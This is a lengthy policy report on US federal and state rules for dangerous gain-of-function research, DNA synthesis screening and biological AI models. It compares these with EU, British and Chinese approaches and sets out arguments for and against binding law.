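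A researcher might also wrongly declare that a project raises no concern. The government calls a declaration of no concern a negative attestation, and the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of them each year. The policy sets no minimum. NIH alone handles tens of thousands of applications annually, so auditing 25% could mean thousands of cases for one new body.

The penalties in the executive order have to make up for this modest chance of detection. A researcher can incur them without lying, by failing to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result. That encourages caution, but it could also lead researchers to send harmless projects for review for fear of misjudging them.

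An institution that accepts any federal life sciences money must also check all its life sciences research, including privately funded work, and report any actual or potential dangerous gain-of-function research every year. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, has written that "the entirety of the biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks", as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports. The duty to report privately funded research does not ban it, and CITI Program, which trains universities in research compliance, cautions its readers against treating the funding prohibition as universal.

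### What the policy requires of AI research

The High-Risk Research Policy deals with AI in one paragraph. It does not prohibit purely computational research, such as developing a model or using one to design a new biological agent, unless the work "involves an entity of concern". The review process applies if a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that came out of computational work, and if doing so would be actual or potential dangerous gain-of-function research. OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

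The exception for entities of concern covers research in a listed country, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or person, largely regardless of how dangerous the model is. If researchers in a listed country trained part of a harmless protein model, the project could not receive federal money. But a project in Boston to train a model that predicts how a virus escapes antibodies could receive federal money without any review under the policy, as long as nobody proposed to build the results.

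A researcher who applies for money to train a model and then make the best designs it generates must attest to the risks before the model exists, so the attestation can cover the project's general aim but not the particular sequences. Continuous evaluation therefore has to catch most of the risk, and it depends on the researcher closely examining each batch of designs before anyone makes them.

The policy also treats information unevenly. Its definition of serious consequences for society can include an information hazard, so reviewers may consider whether the findings of a laboratory experiment would help an attacker. But the definition covers only research "with a biological agent". It therefore excludes training a model on the same findings, which involves only data, even though the model might make those findings much easier to use.

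The 2024 policy, OSTP's *USG Policy Oversight DURC PEPP*, did not make oversight of models compulsory either. It covered in silico research under "Voluntary Guidance". The 2026 policy is clearer about what researchers may do and adds the restriction on foreign partners, but it has no comparable guidance for institutions that want to oversee risky models.

The federal government had planned more advice. A national security memorandum of October 2024 ordered guidance within 540 days on the benefits and risks of in silico research, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024). It also called for voluntary best practices on publishing biological models and datasets. At a National Academies workshop, experts discussed criteria for weighing the benefits and risks of in silico research and ways to share it responsibly. The monitoring group in the 2026 policy has a smaller task,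 with no deadline and no stated duty to publish what it learns.

The light treatment of models fits the administration's other aims. Nextgov notes that the administration launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. There is also a practical argument for waiting until somebody proposes to build a design, since reviewers can assess a specific organism more easily than everything a general model might produce, and most designs are never built. The weakness is that a published model can reach people who will never submit a proposal to a federal agency.

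### How the 2026 Screening Policy works

The 2026 Screening Policy applies at the next stage, when a researcher orders DNA. Grant-holders and any organisation they pass the money to must buy from certified suppliers, which the policy calls "Adherent Suppliers". CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that HHS and the agriculture department will jointly publish the list of these suppliers.

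A supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the individual letters of DNA or RNA) to a NIST-verified screener, which checks it for sequences of concern. The supplier must also verify the customer's identity and keep its screening records for at least eight years. The screener reports any order it flags directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve.

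The main advance on the 2024 Screening Framework is that NIST will check screening, whereas suppliers previously vouched for themselves. NIST will write the standards for screening and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also "red-team" screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises reactions that the journal *Science* collected from American experts, including Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, who considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

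Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy but saw a problem with the 50-nucleotide threshold. An attacker could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. A lower threshold would make this harder, though suppliers would have to screen more small orders, most of them harmless. Data-sharing between suppliers, as the AI Action Plan proposed, could also help them notice a customer who was splitting an order among them.

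The 2024 framework already covered the sale of benchtop synthesisers. According to NTI, the new policy requires the machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, though it allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that this requirement applies only to new machines. Laboratories already own many older ones, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs.

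A grant-holder who buys from an uncertified supplier faces the penalties in the executive order and the threat of a False Claims Act case. The supplier's main incentive is commercial, since it would lose its federally funded customers if it dropped off the list of certified suppliers.

### How far the policies have taken effect

In early December 2026, the strictest parts of the High-Risk Research Policy were in force, but the system for granting approvals was not. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued on 28 July, kept all potential dangerous gain-of-function projects on hold. The pause will end only when agencies issue their guidance and the government-wide review body is ready. NIH does not appear to have published its guidance by early December, although the 120-day deadline passed in November. Some scientists have therefore been waiting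 since mid-2025 to learn whether they can resume their work.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | Agencies set up the government-wide review body |
| 17 November 2026 | Agencies issue guidance to institutions, and officials draw up lists of entities of concern |
| 16 January 2027 | Institutions set up their own review bodies and training, and agencies put the penalties into grants and contracts |
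| October 2027 | The 2026 Screening Policy takes full effect, after a phase-in of 340 days |

The policy is inconsistent about some of these duties. Its introduction gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, but its implementation section gives funding agencies 120 days. CITI Program also found that one passage requires the institutional review bodies only where research might be dangerous gain-of-function work, while another requires them at every institution that receives federal life sciences money. Under the broader requirement, a small college with one grant to study wildflowers would need a five-member panel.

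In early December, the 2026 Screening Policy was a month old and its requirement to use certified suppliers had not yet taken effect. The policy has replaced the 2024 framework, but the relevant parts of the older HHS guidance remain until the new system is fully in place. A laboratory's choice of supplier therefore still depends largely on the voluntary approach that the policy is meant to end.

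### Two teams with the same model

Suppose two teams want to make a better vaccine against a respiratory virus. One works at a university on an NIH grant. The other is a start-up with private investors and no federal money. Each trains a model to design more stable versions of one of the virus's surface proteins, then orders DNA for the best designs. The table assumes that both 2026 policies are fully in force.

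| Step | University group | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the money | The lead researcher attests to the risks, and the university certifies the application | Investors set any conditions |
| Training the model | The work can go ahead without review unless an entity of concern takes part | Neither policy applies |
| Releasing the model | Neither policy requires a safety test or limits on access | The company decides |
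| Ordering the DNA | The group must use a certified supplier, which screens orders of 50 or more nucleotides | The company may use any supplier, including one that does not screen |
| Buying a benchtop machine | The machine must come from a certified supplier and refuse unauthorised jobs | The company may buy a machine without these controls if it can find one |
| Testing the protein by itself | The group keeps checking for unexpected risks | The government encourages similar checks but does not require them |
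| Putting a new protein into a live virus | If the virus might become more dangerous, the group must pause and seek review | No funding condition applies, though the Select Agent laws do if the virus is a listed one |

The university group has more paperwork from the start, but neither team has to test its model or limit who can use it. The difference in oversight becomes substantial when they order DNA, and it is greatest at the last step, where the university group could need a national review body's approval for an experiment that the company might run with only its own.

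The start-up could come under the rules without changing its science. If the university hired it to do part of the funded project, the start-up would have to use certified suppliers for that work. If it won a federal life sciences grant of its own, it would have to check all its life sciences research against the High-Risk Research Policy, because the policy's definition of a research institution includes companies. If the university group paid for the live-virus experiment with a private donation, the university would still have to report the experiment to its main federal funder.

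### Who is left out

Funding conditions work best against accidents and poor judgement in publicly funded science. Researchers in publicly funded laboratories want to keep their grants, and their employers can usually stop them from doing unsafe work. A funding ban is therefore a reasonable way to deal with dangerous gain-of-function research at universities.

Funding conditions are a weaker defence against deliberate misuse. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant, and can choose a supplier that does not screen. Under the 2026 Screening Policy, agencies should encourage screening of all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism to achieve this. Suppliers with both public and private customers may decide to screen everyone. Those that sell only to private customers have little reason to bear the cost, and can undercut the firms that do. Gronvall adds that the policy applies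 only within the United States, and that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering DNA made from scratch.

The government accepts that funding conditions have this limit. A footnote in the High-Risk Research Policy states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require further legislation. The strategy for research without federal money was due in November 2025, but in July 2026 the policy still described this as a subject for a working group to explore. Congress is considering bills that would extend DNA screening to private buyers.

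The gap for AI models is partly a choice. Companies that build chatbots do not depend on NIH grants, so a funder has little influence over them, but Hanke and colleagues observed that most developers of biological models are academics. A funding agency could require a risk assessment before paying to train such a model, or require managed access for the riskiest ones. The 2026 policies do neither. Opponents of binding rules may consider that wise, but the decision is little evidence of how far a funding condition could go.

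### Whether the money and the rules will last

The 2026 Screening Policy gives NIST several new duties, but they are "subject to the availability of funding", according to NTI. Endy warned that NIST has to do a great deal in a short time and may not get the budget. A supplier cannot qualify without using a screener that NIST has verified. If the tests run late, the government could postpone the purchasing rule, or enforce it with too few approved suppliers to meet demand. It could also approve screeners after superficial tests, which would return the system to something close to self-certification. NIST will also need to keep its tests up to date as design tools produce harmful sequences that look less like known ones.

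A future president could also undo both policies without Congress. President Trump, for example, ordered the replacement of the 2024 dual-use policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. NIH had told grant-holders in January how it would apply the rules. Institutions had already prepared to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The 2026 policy is the government's fifth on this kind of research since 2012.

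Defenders of funding conditions can reply that rules about a fast-moving technology should be easy to change. The 2026 policies both call for a review at least every four years, and an agency that found a serious gap could act sooner. But a sudden reversal wastes what institutions have built, which they could adapt under a planned revision. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a statute for DNA screening partly to avoid such reversals, and LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB4729* (2025) describes a bill that would write the executive order into law. Without a statute, a university that spent months preparing for the 2024 policy has some reason to hesitate before hiring permanent staff to carry out the new one.

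## The case for binding law

Supporters of a statute want one mainly because guidance and grant conditions miss so many people, though a statute would also outlast a change of president. About 25% of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite experts who think 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened. Most of those orders are presumably harmless, but an attacker can choose where to buy, so even a few firms that do not screen could undo much of the protection the others provide.

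Those firms also have a commercial advantage. A supplier that screens must pay specialists to examine flagged orders, and some of its customers wait longer for their DNA. A careless competitor can charge less and deliver sooner. As NTI notes, the White House acknowledges in the preamble to the 2026 Screening Policy that responsible firms have had to compete at this disadvantage. Emily Leproust, chief executive of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, says that the vast majority of suppliers are good actors but some are not, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026).

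Hovde and her co-authors interviewed DNA suppliers and the scientists who buy from them. Nearly all said that the biggest burden of screening was uncertainty. Suppliers did not know how much checking was enough, or whether they were spending more on it than their competitors. Scientists did not know which sequences a supplier would flag, or which documents would clear an order. Two of the three authors work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for a screening law, and they treat this uncertainty as a reason to have one. Voluntary standards from NIST could also remove much of the uncertainty, but they could not stop a careless firm from undercutting the rest. Competition is therefore a stronger argument for a law than uncertainty.

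Academics who develop AI models want to publish quickly, and many know little about biosecurity. Companies watch their rivals, as the clause on competitors in OpenAI's 2025 framework showed. A law that bound all developers would make it harder for any of them to justify lax safeguards by pointing to a less careful competitor.

### Compulsory tests for advanced biological models

*AI and biosecurity*, published in *Science* in August 2024 by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, proposed a law to regulate the models themselves. Two of the group had signed the protein designers' commitments as supporters, but the group did not think voluntary promises were enough. They argued that governments do not rely on scientists' promises to protect human research subjects or to contain live Ebola virus, and that some biological models now deserve formal oversight too.

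Under their plan, a federal agency could order an independent evaluation of certain models before release and impose safety measures if necessary. The rules would apply to companies and universities alike, whoever paid for the work. They would initially cover two classes of model:

- models trained with very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data
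- models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread.

The authors would leave all other biological models unregulated, because they thought that trying to control a vast area of AI research would probably do more harm than good. The agency would presume that even the models it covered should be open. It would restrict access, or require the developer to keep the model on its own computers and let others send requests to it, only if the test results justified this.

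The tests would check whether a model could make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, or help it evade immunity and medical treatment. Building a model's most dangerous designs to see whether they work would itself be risky, so the proposal includes substitutes. For example, evaluators could ask an AI-controlled robot to make a harmless pathogen and measure what share of the steps it completed alone. Officials would decide in advance what share was too high.

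The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is very high for a biological model. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in training by multiplying a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the units of training data and then by six. The largest version of Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about nine trillion base pairs, which gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fiftieth of the threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the source of the 10²⁶ figure, had a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Evo 2 would have exceeded easily. In practice, then, the 2024 proposal would cover biological models mainly through its clause on sensitive data, and an agency can apply that clause only if it knows what data each developer used.

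Retraining is another difficulty. The developers of the first Evo model left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, then published the model's weights. Within weeks, other scientists had retrained it on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses belonged to a benign family, but the episode shows that evaluators would have to test what a model could do after cheap retraining as well as at release. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that oversight must allow for this, but they do not settle who would be responsible for the altered model.

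Some scientists think a law on models is unnecessary because a digital design is harmless until somebody makes it. They would screen DNA orders instead. Bloomfield and colleagues also want compulsory DNA screening, but doubt that it is enough. Chemists have known how to make short strands of DNA for more than four decades, and a skilled person can join these into a whole viral genome without placing a suspicious order.

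### The open letter of June 2026

DNA screening has since attracted much wider support than rules on models. On 3 June 2026, two Washington think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, published an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces the letter. Supporters included both chief executives of major AI companies and AI sceptics, along with life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials. Some members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium also signed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

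The signatories asked for a law requiring DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to screen requests for sequences of concern and to verify customers. They also wanted suppliers to record orders so that investigators could trace a threat that screening had missed, including one assembled from pieces that looked harmless separately. They expected the risk of being traced to deter some people. They wanted Congress to act that session, and encouraged states to consider their own requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

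The signatories disagree about a great deal, but the letter made agreement easier by not requiring them to settle those differences. It describes the evidence on present-day AI risk as "genuinely mixed". Its case is based on improvement in AI, including models that outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, and on a concern about synthetic DNA that predates AI by decades. People who think AI adds little to the danger can therefore still sign it.

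The proposal probably also attracted signatures because it would require little of most signatories. DNA suppliers would have to do the screening, and many of the largest already do. AI companies would not have to test or withhold any model. Biologists could still build and publish design tools, though they would face some extra checks when ordering DNA. The letter is therefore good evidence of support for a law on DNA orders, but almost no evidence of support for the model evaluations that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed.

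### The bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced a bill along these lines in January 2026. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would cover anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and anyone, including resellers, who supplies them with synthesis machines. It would apply whether or not the buyer has a federal grant.

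The Commerce Department would write the rules within a year of enactment and update them at least every two years. NIST would develop the technical standards and test screening methods. Suppliers would undergo audits and surprise tests, and could lose their certification if they failed and did not correct the problem. They would also share information about suspicious orders through a system designed to protect customers' privacy. The system could catch someone who split an order among several companies, a tactic Kevin Esvelt worries about under the 2026 Screening Policy.

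The Attorney General would enforce the rules in civil court, with damages of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation. Those sums could hurt a start-up, but losing certification might be worse for a large supplier, because recipients of federal funds could no longer buy from it.

The bill leaves out some things its supporters want. It has no explicit requirement to keep records of ordinary orders, a central request of the open letter, though the Commerce Department might add one. It also places no duties on AI model developers.

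The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August 2026 and also has bipartisan support. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) gives its stated purpose as improving the security of DNA synthesis in "interstate and foreign commerce" and lists it as awaiting action in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. That wording suggests a wider reach than the Senate bill, which focuses on sales to people in the United States. NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them. The combined law it recommends would cover sales to foreign and American customers, with the Commerce Department writing the rules and NIST testing the screeners.

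Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress.

A less demanding bill, H.R. 3029, has got further. It passed the House on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). The bill supports the development of voluntary standards for screening, and its backers present the voluntary approach as an advantage. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* summarises the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". Such standards could define how much checking is enough, but a supplier could still ignore them and undercut the rest.

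### State laws and proposals for AI developers

Some states have already passed AI laws that explicitly cover biological weapons. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help in making a biological or chemical weapon. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law requires these developers to follow the safety rules they publish, but largely lets them choose those rules. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

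States have also passed or proposed laws on synthetic DNA. A 2022 California statute covers purchases by the state's public universities, and Mehta and Hopkins, in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, list bills in California and New York that would require screening more widely. National suppliers would prefer one federal rule to several state ones, which gives them another reason to support a bill in Congress, especially if more states act first.

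The framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 is closer to the evaluations Bloomfield and colleagues wanted. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that automates research and development. It would require testing and accountability to a government agency, and it includes measures to help society withstand biological and cyber threats that get past the developers. But its testing duties fall on frontier developers, the companies with the most advanced AI models, so a university team with a specialised genome model would probably have no duties under it.

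Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to regulate more broadly, covering advanced models and autonomous laboratories that exceed set levels of computing power and biological capability, either alone or in combination. The law could therefore cover a chatbot and a design tool that are each below the limit but exceed it when connected. Developers would test for biosecurity risks before deployment, monitor misuse afterwards and report incidents. CAISI or another federal body would set the standards.

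### The European Union's code and the law behind it

The European Union already has binding duties of this kind for general-purpose models. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that offer such models in the EU, wherever they are based. The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk", and the law presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

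The details of how to test a chatbot for help with biological weapons are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not in the Act. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they are meeting their legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined when it came out but has the same duties under the Act.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which started in September 2024. About 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups, could comment on three successive drafts. The model developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, and some campaigners complained that this gave the companies better access. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act. The Commission and the member states then accepted it as an adequate way to comply.

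The Code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The developer must assess whether its model makes such an attack much easier to carry out or much more harmful. It must describe risk levels in advance, test the model against them, and report the results to the AI Office when it puts the model on the market. Outside evaluators should normally take part. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 covers the same four risks, which suggests that the Code is influencing how companies organise their own rules.

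Companies keep much of the discretion under the Code. Each defines its own risk levels and decides how much risk is acceptable, though the AI Office can challenge those choices. A company can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. Two signatories could therefore rate the same model differently and both believe they had followed the Code. This looks a lot like self-governance, except that a public authority can demand evidence and impose a fine.

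Many biological design tools fall outside these rules because they are not general-purpose models. As a rough test, the Commission looks for training that took more than 10²³ operations and an ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. Evo 2's training exceeded that threshold, but the model generates DNA rather than language, images or video. Even if the Commission classified it as general-purpose, its training used far fewer operations than the level at which the law presumes systemic risk. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and biological design is not on its separate list of high-risk uses. If a chatbot operates a design tool for its user, the chatbot's developer may have to consider that combination, but the design tool's maker would usually have no such duty.

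The EU is dealing with DNA separately. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

### Britain, China and New Zealand

Britain has no general statute on AI models. The AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation for its tests and cannot block a release. The government's 2024 guidance on DNA screening is also voluntary. British law is stricter about laboratories. Anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must notify the Home Office, regardless of who funds the research.

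China has stronger legal powers over laboratories than over DNA orders. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires organisations to register higher-risk biotechnology research or obtain approval for it, whether or not the state funds the work. Mehta and Hopkins found no national policy on DNA screening in China, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and say they screen. Companies that offer certain AI chatbots to the public must pass a security assessment, which focuses on political and other prohibited content.

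New Zealand's government proposed compulsory DNA screening as part of a bill on gene technology. A dispute over genetically modified organisms has stalled the bill, and with it the screening rule, which few people oppose.

| Place | Rules on DNA orders | Rules on AI models that cover biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Funding conditions, with bills to cover private buyers | Mostly guidance and developers' own frameworks |
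| California | Statute on public universities' purchases, with a wider bill introduced in 2026 | Statute for the largest general-purpose models |
| European Union | Industry practice, with a proposed law | Statute for general-purpose models, with a voluntary code |
| Britain | Guidance | Voluntary testing |
| China | Voluntary screening by some suppliers | Statutory controls on public chatbots, with biological risks mainly in guidance |

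### How far one country's law can reach

A national law does not bind a supplier that has no dealings with the country. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, but a determined buyer still has many suppliers to try.

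Mehta and Hopkins answer that access to the American market gives the United States influence abroad. American customers buy roughly 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and any foreign company that wanted to keep them would have to screen. Because such a company might well screen its other orders too, they estimate that an American law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. They also suggest writing screening into trade agreements, so that countries recognise each other's certificates. These measures would greatly reduce careless sales but offer less protection against an attacker who looks for a supplier in the other half.

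Models are harder to control than DNA because they can be distributed without a physical shipment, but relatively few countries produce them. Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications on biological models and found that 58% had an American author, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computing power. An American law on releasing models could therefore have covered most of the leading developers in 2024, though the American share may have fallen since. Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to agree on common standards, but would rather have effective tests in the leading countries than wait for every country to accept the same ones.

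A statute that stopped American scientists from publishing model weights might also face a constitutional challenge. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. That protection is not absolute, and courts have not settled whether it covers model weights. A narrow law backed by clear evidence of danger would be easier to defend than a general ban.

### Keeping a law up to date

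Opponents of legislation often argue that AI changes faster than Congress can amend a statute. DNA screening already illustrates the problem. Most systems compare an order with known pathogens and toxins, and The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks different but keeps its dangerous function. If a law required suppliers to check a fixed list, they could comply and still miss such a sequence.

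The usual remedy is to put the duty in the statute and leave the technical details to an agency. Under the Senate bill, officials could add a sequence to the list provisionally through a fast procedure, and NIST would work on models that predict what a sequence does. Mehta and Hopkins favour standards based on how well a screening tool detects dangerous functions, which should stay useful longer than a list. Bloomfield and colleagues would let the regulator change which AI models the law covers, within limits set by Congress. In the EU, the Commission can already adjust the computing threshold without a new act.

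Guidance can also be slow to change. The US health department first published its screening guidance in 2010 and did not replace it until 2023, even though doing so did not require a vote in Congress. Mistakes in a statute are harder to correct, however. The enforcement clause of the Senate bill refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist. A committee can easily correct that now, but after enactment it would take another act of Congress.

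### Whether large firms would capture the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Here, established companies might support a law because they can afford to comply and new competitors cannot. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed the Senate bill partly because many leading American firms already meet the standards it would set. This makes the bill look practical, but it also means the law would add little to those firms' costs and more to those of companies that have yet to build a screening system.

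Hovde and colleagues think that regulatory capture is unlikely in DNA synthesis. About four companies control much of the bulk market, where the savings from large-scale manufacturing already keep newcomers out more effectively than screening does. Dozens of smaller companies make long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a small part of the cost. Free screening software is also available. A small company that designs each order with its customer may already know the customer well, so regulators could ask it for simpler paperwork.

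This is a reasonable answer for specialised suppliers, but it does not remove the large firms' advantage. Free software flags an order, but an expert still has to decide whether to fill it. Hovde and colleagues say that review is the more expensive part, and acknowledge that larger companies can spread fixed costs over more orders. A new company trying to sell ordinary DNA cheaply would be at the greatest disadvantage.

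The Senate bill includes some help for smaller suppliers. Officials would give technical advice on ambiguous orders, exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and allow faster review for established institutions such as universities. Mehta and Hopkins also want a larger market in independent screening services, so that small suppliers could buy the expertise. But they warn against requiring outside screeners before there are enough of them and reliable ways to test their work. Otherwise the screening companies could become a bottleneck and charge suppliers whatever they liked.

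Lawmakers can protect small AI developers by regulating only the largest companies, as California does. That makes regulatory capture less likely, but it leaves out the academic teams that build most biological design tools. Bloomfield and colleagues would include such a team if its training data were sensitive enough, and they want the agency to have enough money to evaluate models quickly. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would add tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits for organisations that arrange independent audits and rigorous testing. Large companies could get these benefits more easily than a university laboratory could, unless the government also paid for the laboratory's audit.

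## The case that new rules on models are premature

Laws that make developers test their biological models are worth having only if the models add much to biosecurity risk, and some researchers think nobody has shown that they do. They accept that AI might one day help someone make a pathogen, but they doubt that governments know enough to say which models to regulate or what to test them for. A law written too early could slow harmless research and still fail to cover the dangerous models.

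Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) make the fullest version of this argument in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the published research and concluded that it did not support the popular concern about AI and biology. The group included academics from Stanford, Princeton and MIT, and staff of Cohere and Mistral AI, two companies that rules on models would affect.

### A design is not yet a weapon

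An attacker with a good design still has to obtain materials, make the agent, grow and test it, and spread it. Help with one step may not change the outcome much. Suppose an untrained person has a one-in-ten chance of success at each of these four steps. The chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. A chatbot that made the first step certain would raise it to one in 1,000, so almost everyone would still fail. Peppin and colleagues therefore want researchers to study all the steps instead of testing only a model's knowledge. But this argument is weaker if AI helps throughout, because doubling the chance at every step would make success 16 times as likely.

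Laboratory skill is a large part of their case. Much of this skill is tacit, meaning that people gain it through practice and cannot easily get it from text. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Even with state support, scientists in the Soviet weapons programme found new strains of bacteria hard to produce. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also describes the main barrier for an untrained person as often being skill rather than knowledge.

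The barriers vary by agent, though. A table that Peppin and colleagues adapted from a 2018 National Academies report rates them as high for a newly created pathogen but only medium for a known virus. Recreating a known virus does not require a design tool, so a chatbot's practical advice may matter more in that case.

The sceptics also considered design tools too unreliable to cause alarm. AlphaFold's predicted protein structures, for example, had worked less well in drug design than structures measured by experiment. Better tools would need data that is expensive to produce and often proprietary, so Peppin and colleagues expected uneven progress.

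### The early studies

By late 2024, four main studies had examined whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. In the first, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The organisers warned that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but they did not check what the students could have found with a search engine. RAND, a research organisation, added that comparison in a study of 45 people, and the teams with a chatbot did not write significantly better plans. OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates, and also found no significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without saying how many people took part. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had a role in three of the four studies.

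These results gave little reason for alarm, but they are also weak evidence of safety, because small trials can easily miss a real effect and the models tested are now years out of date. Peppin and colleagues themselves wrote that dismissing the risk would be "irresponsible".

Their criticism of computing thresholds has held up better. They pointed out that a small model can match a larger one, and that a developer could escape a special threshold for biological models by changing the share of biological data in the training set. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) notes that larger biological models still do not consistently outperform smaller ones. Catalogues of these models record their size and availability, which do not show what the models enable people to do. Aharony is not sceptical about the risk and wants much more safety research. Still,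 lawmakers can hardly set a sensible limit on an ability that few people have measured.

### Openness and the cost of waiting

Sceptics also fear that rules would slow the people who build defences. AlphaFold was trained on about 200,000 protein structures from a public database. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which variants would escape immunity and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, as Chan and colleagues recount. One model improved an antibody's binding to resistant variants by up to 37 times, according to Aharony. If developers had needed permission to release such tools, some of this work might have come later, and delays do the most harm during an outbreak.

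The benefits are harder to quantify. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of the economic value of advanced general-purpose models with public weights, so they relied on broader estimates, such as €65–95 billion a year for open science in the European Union. Their main concern is that nobody can recall a model after its weights are public.

The case for waiting is weaker when a model's release can't be reversed. If new evidence shows that a chatbot is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggests that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that situation if misuse is unlikely, but not when a release is irreversible. Many of the riskier biological design tools are already open-source, so a late rule would do little about the copies in circulation.

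### The National Academies' findings of March 2025

The sceptics gained support from the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the work of an expert committee. It assessed how much biological design tools could add to three possible harms, as of March 2025:

- **Designing toxins.** Tools could already do this, but the harm would probably be local.
- **Making an existing pathogen more virulent.** Tools might predict some specific features related to virulence. They lacked enough data, and could not model the many interactions and evolutionary pressures involved.
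- **Designing a new virus from scratch.** No available tool could do this, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

The committee also found that AI did not necessarily make it easier to produce a design physically, although automated laboratories might later change that.

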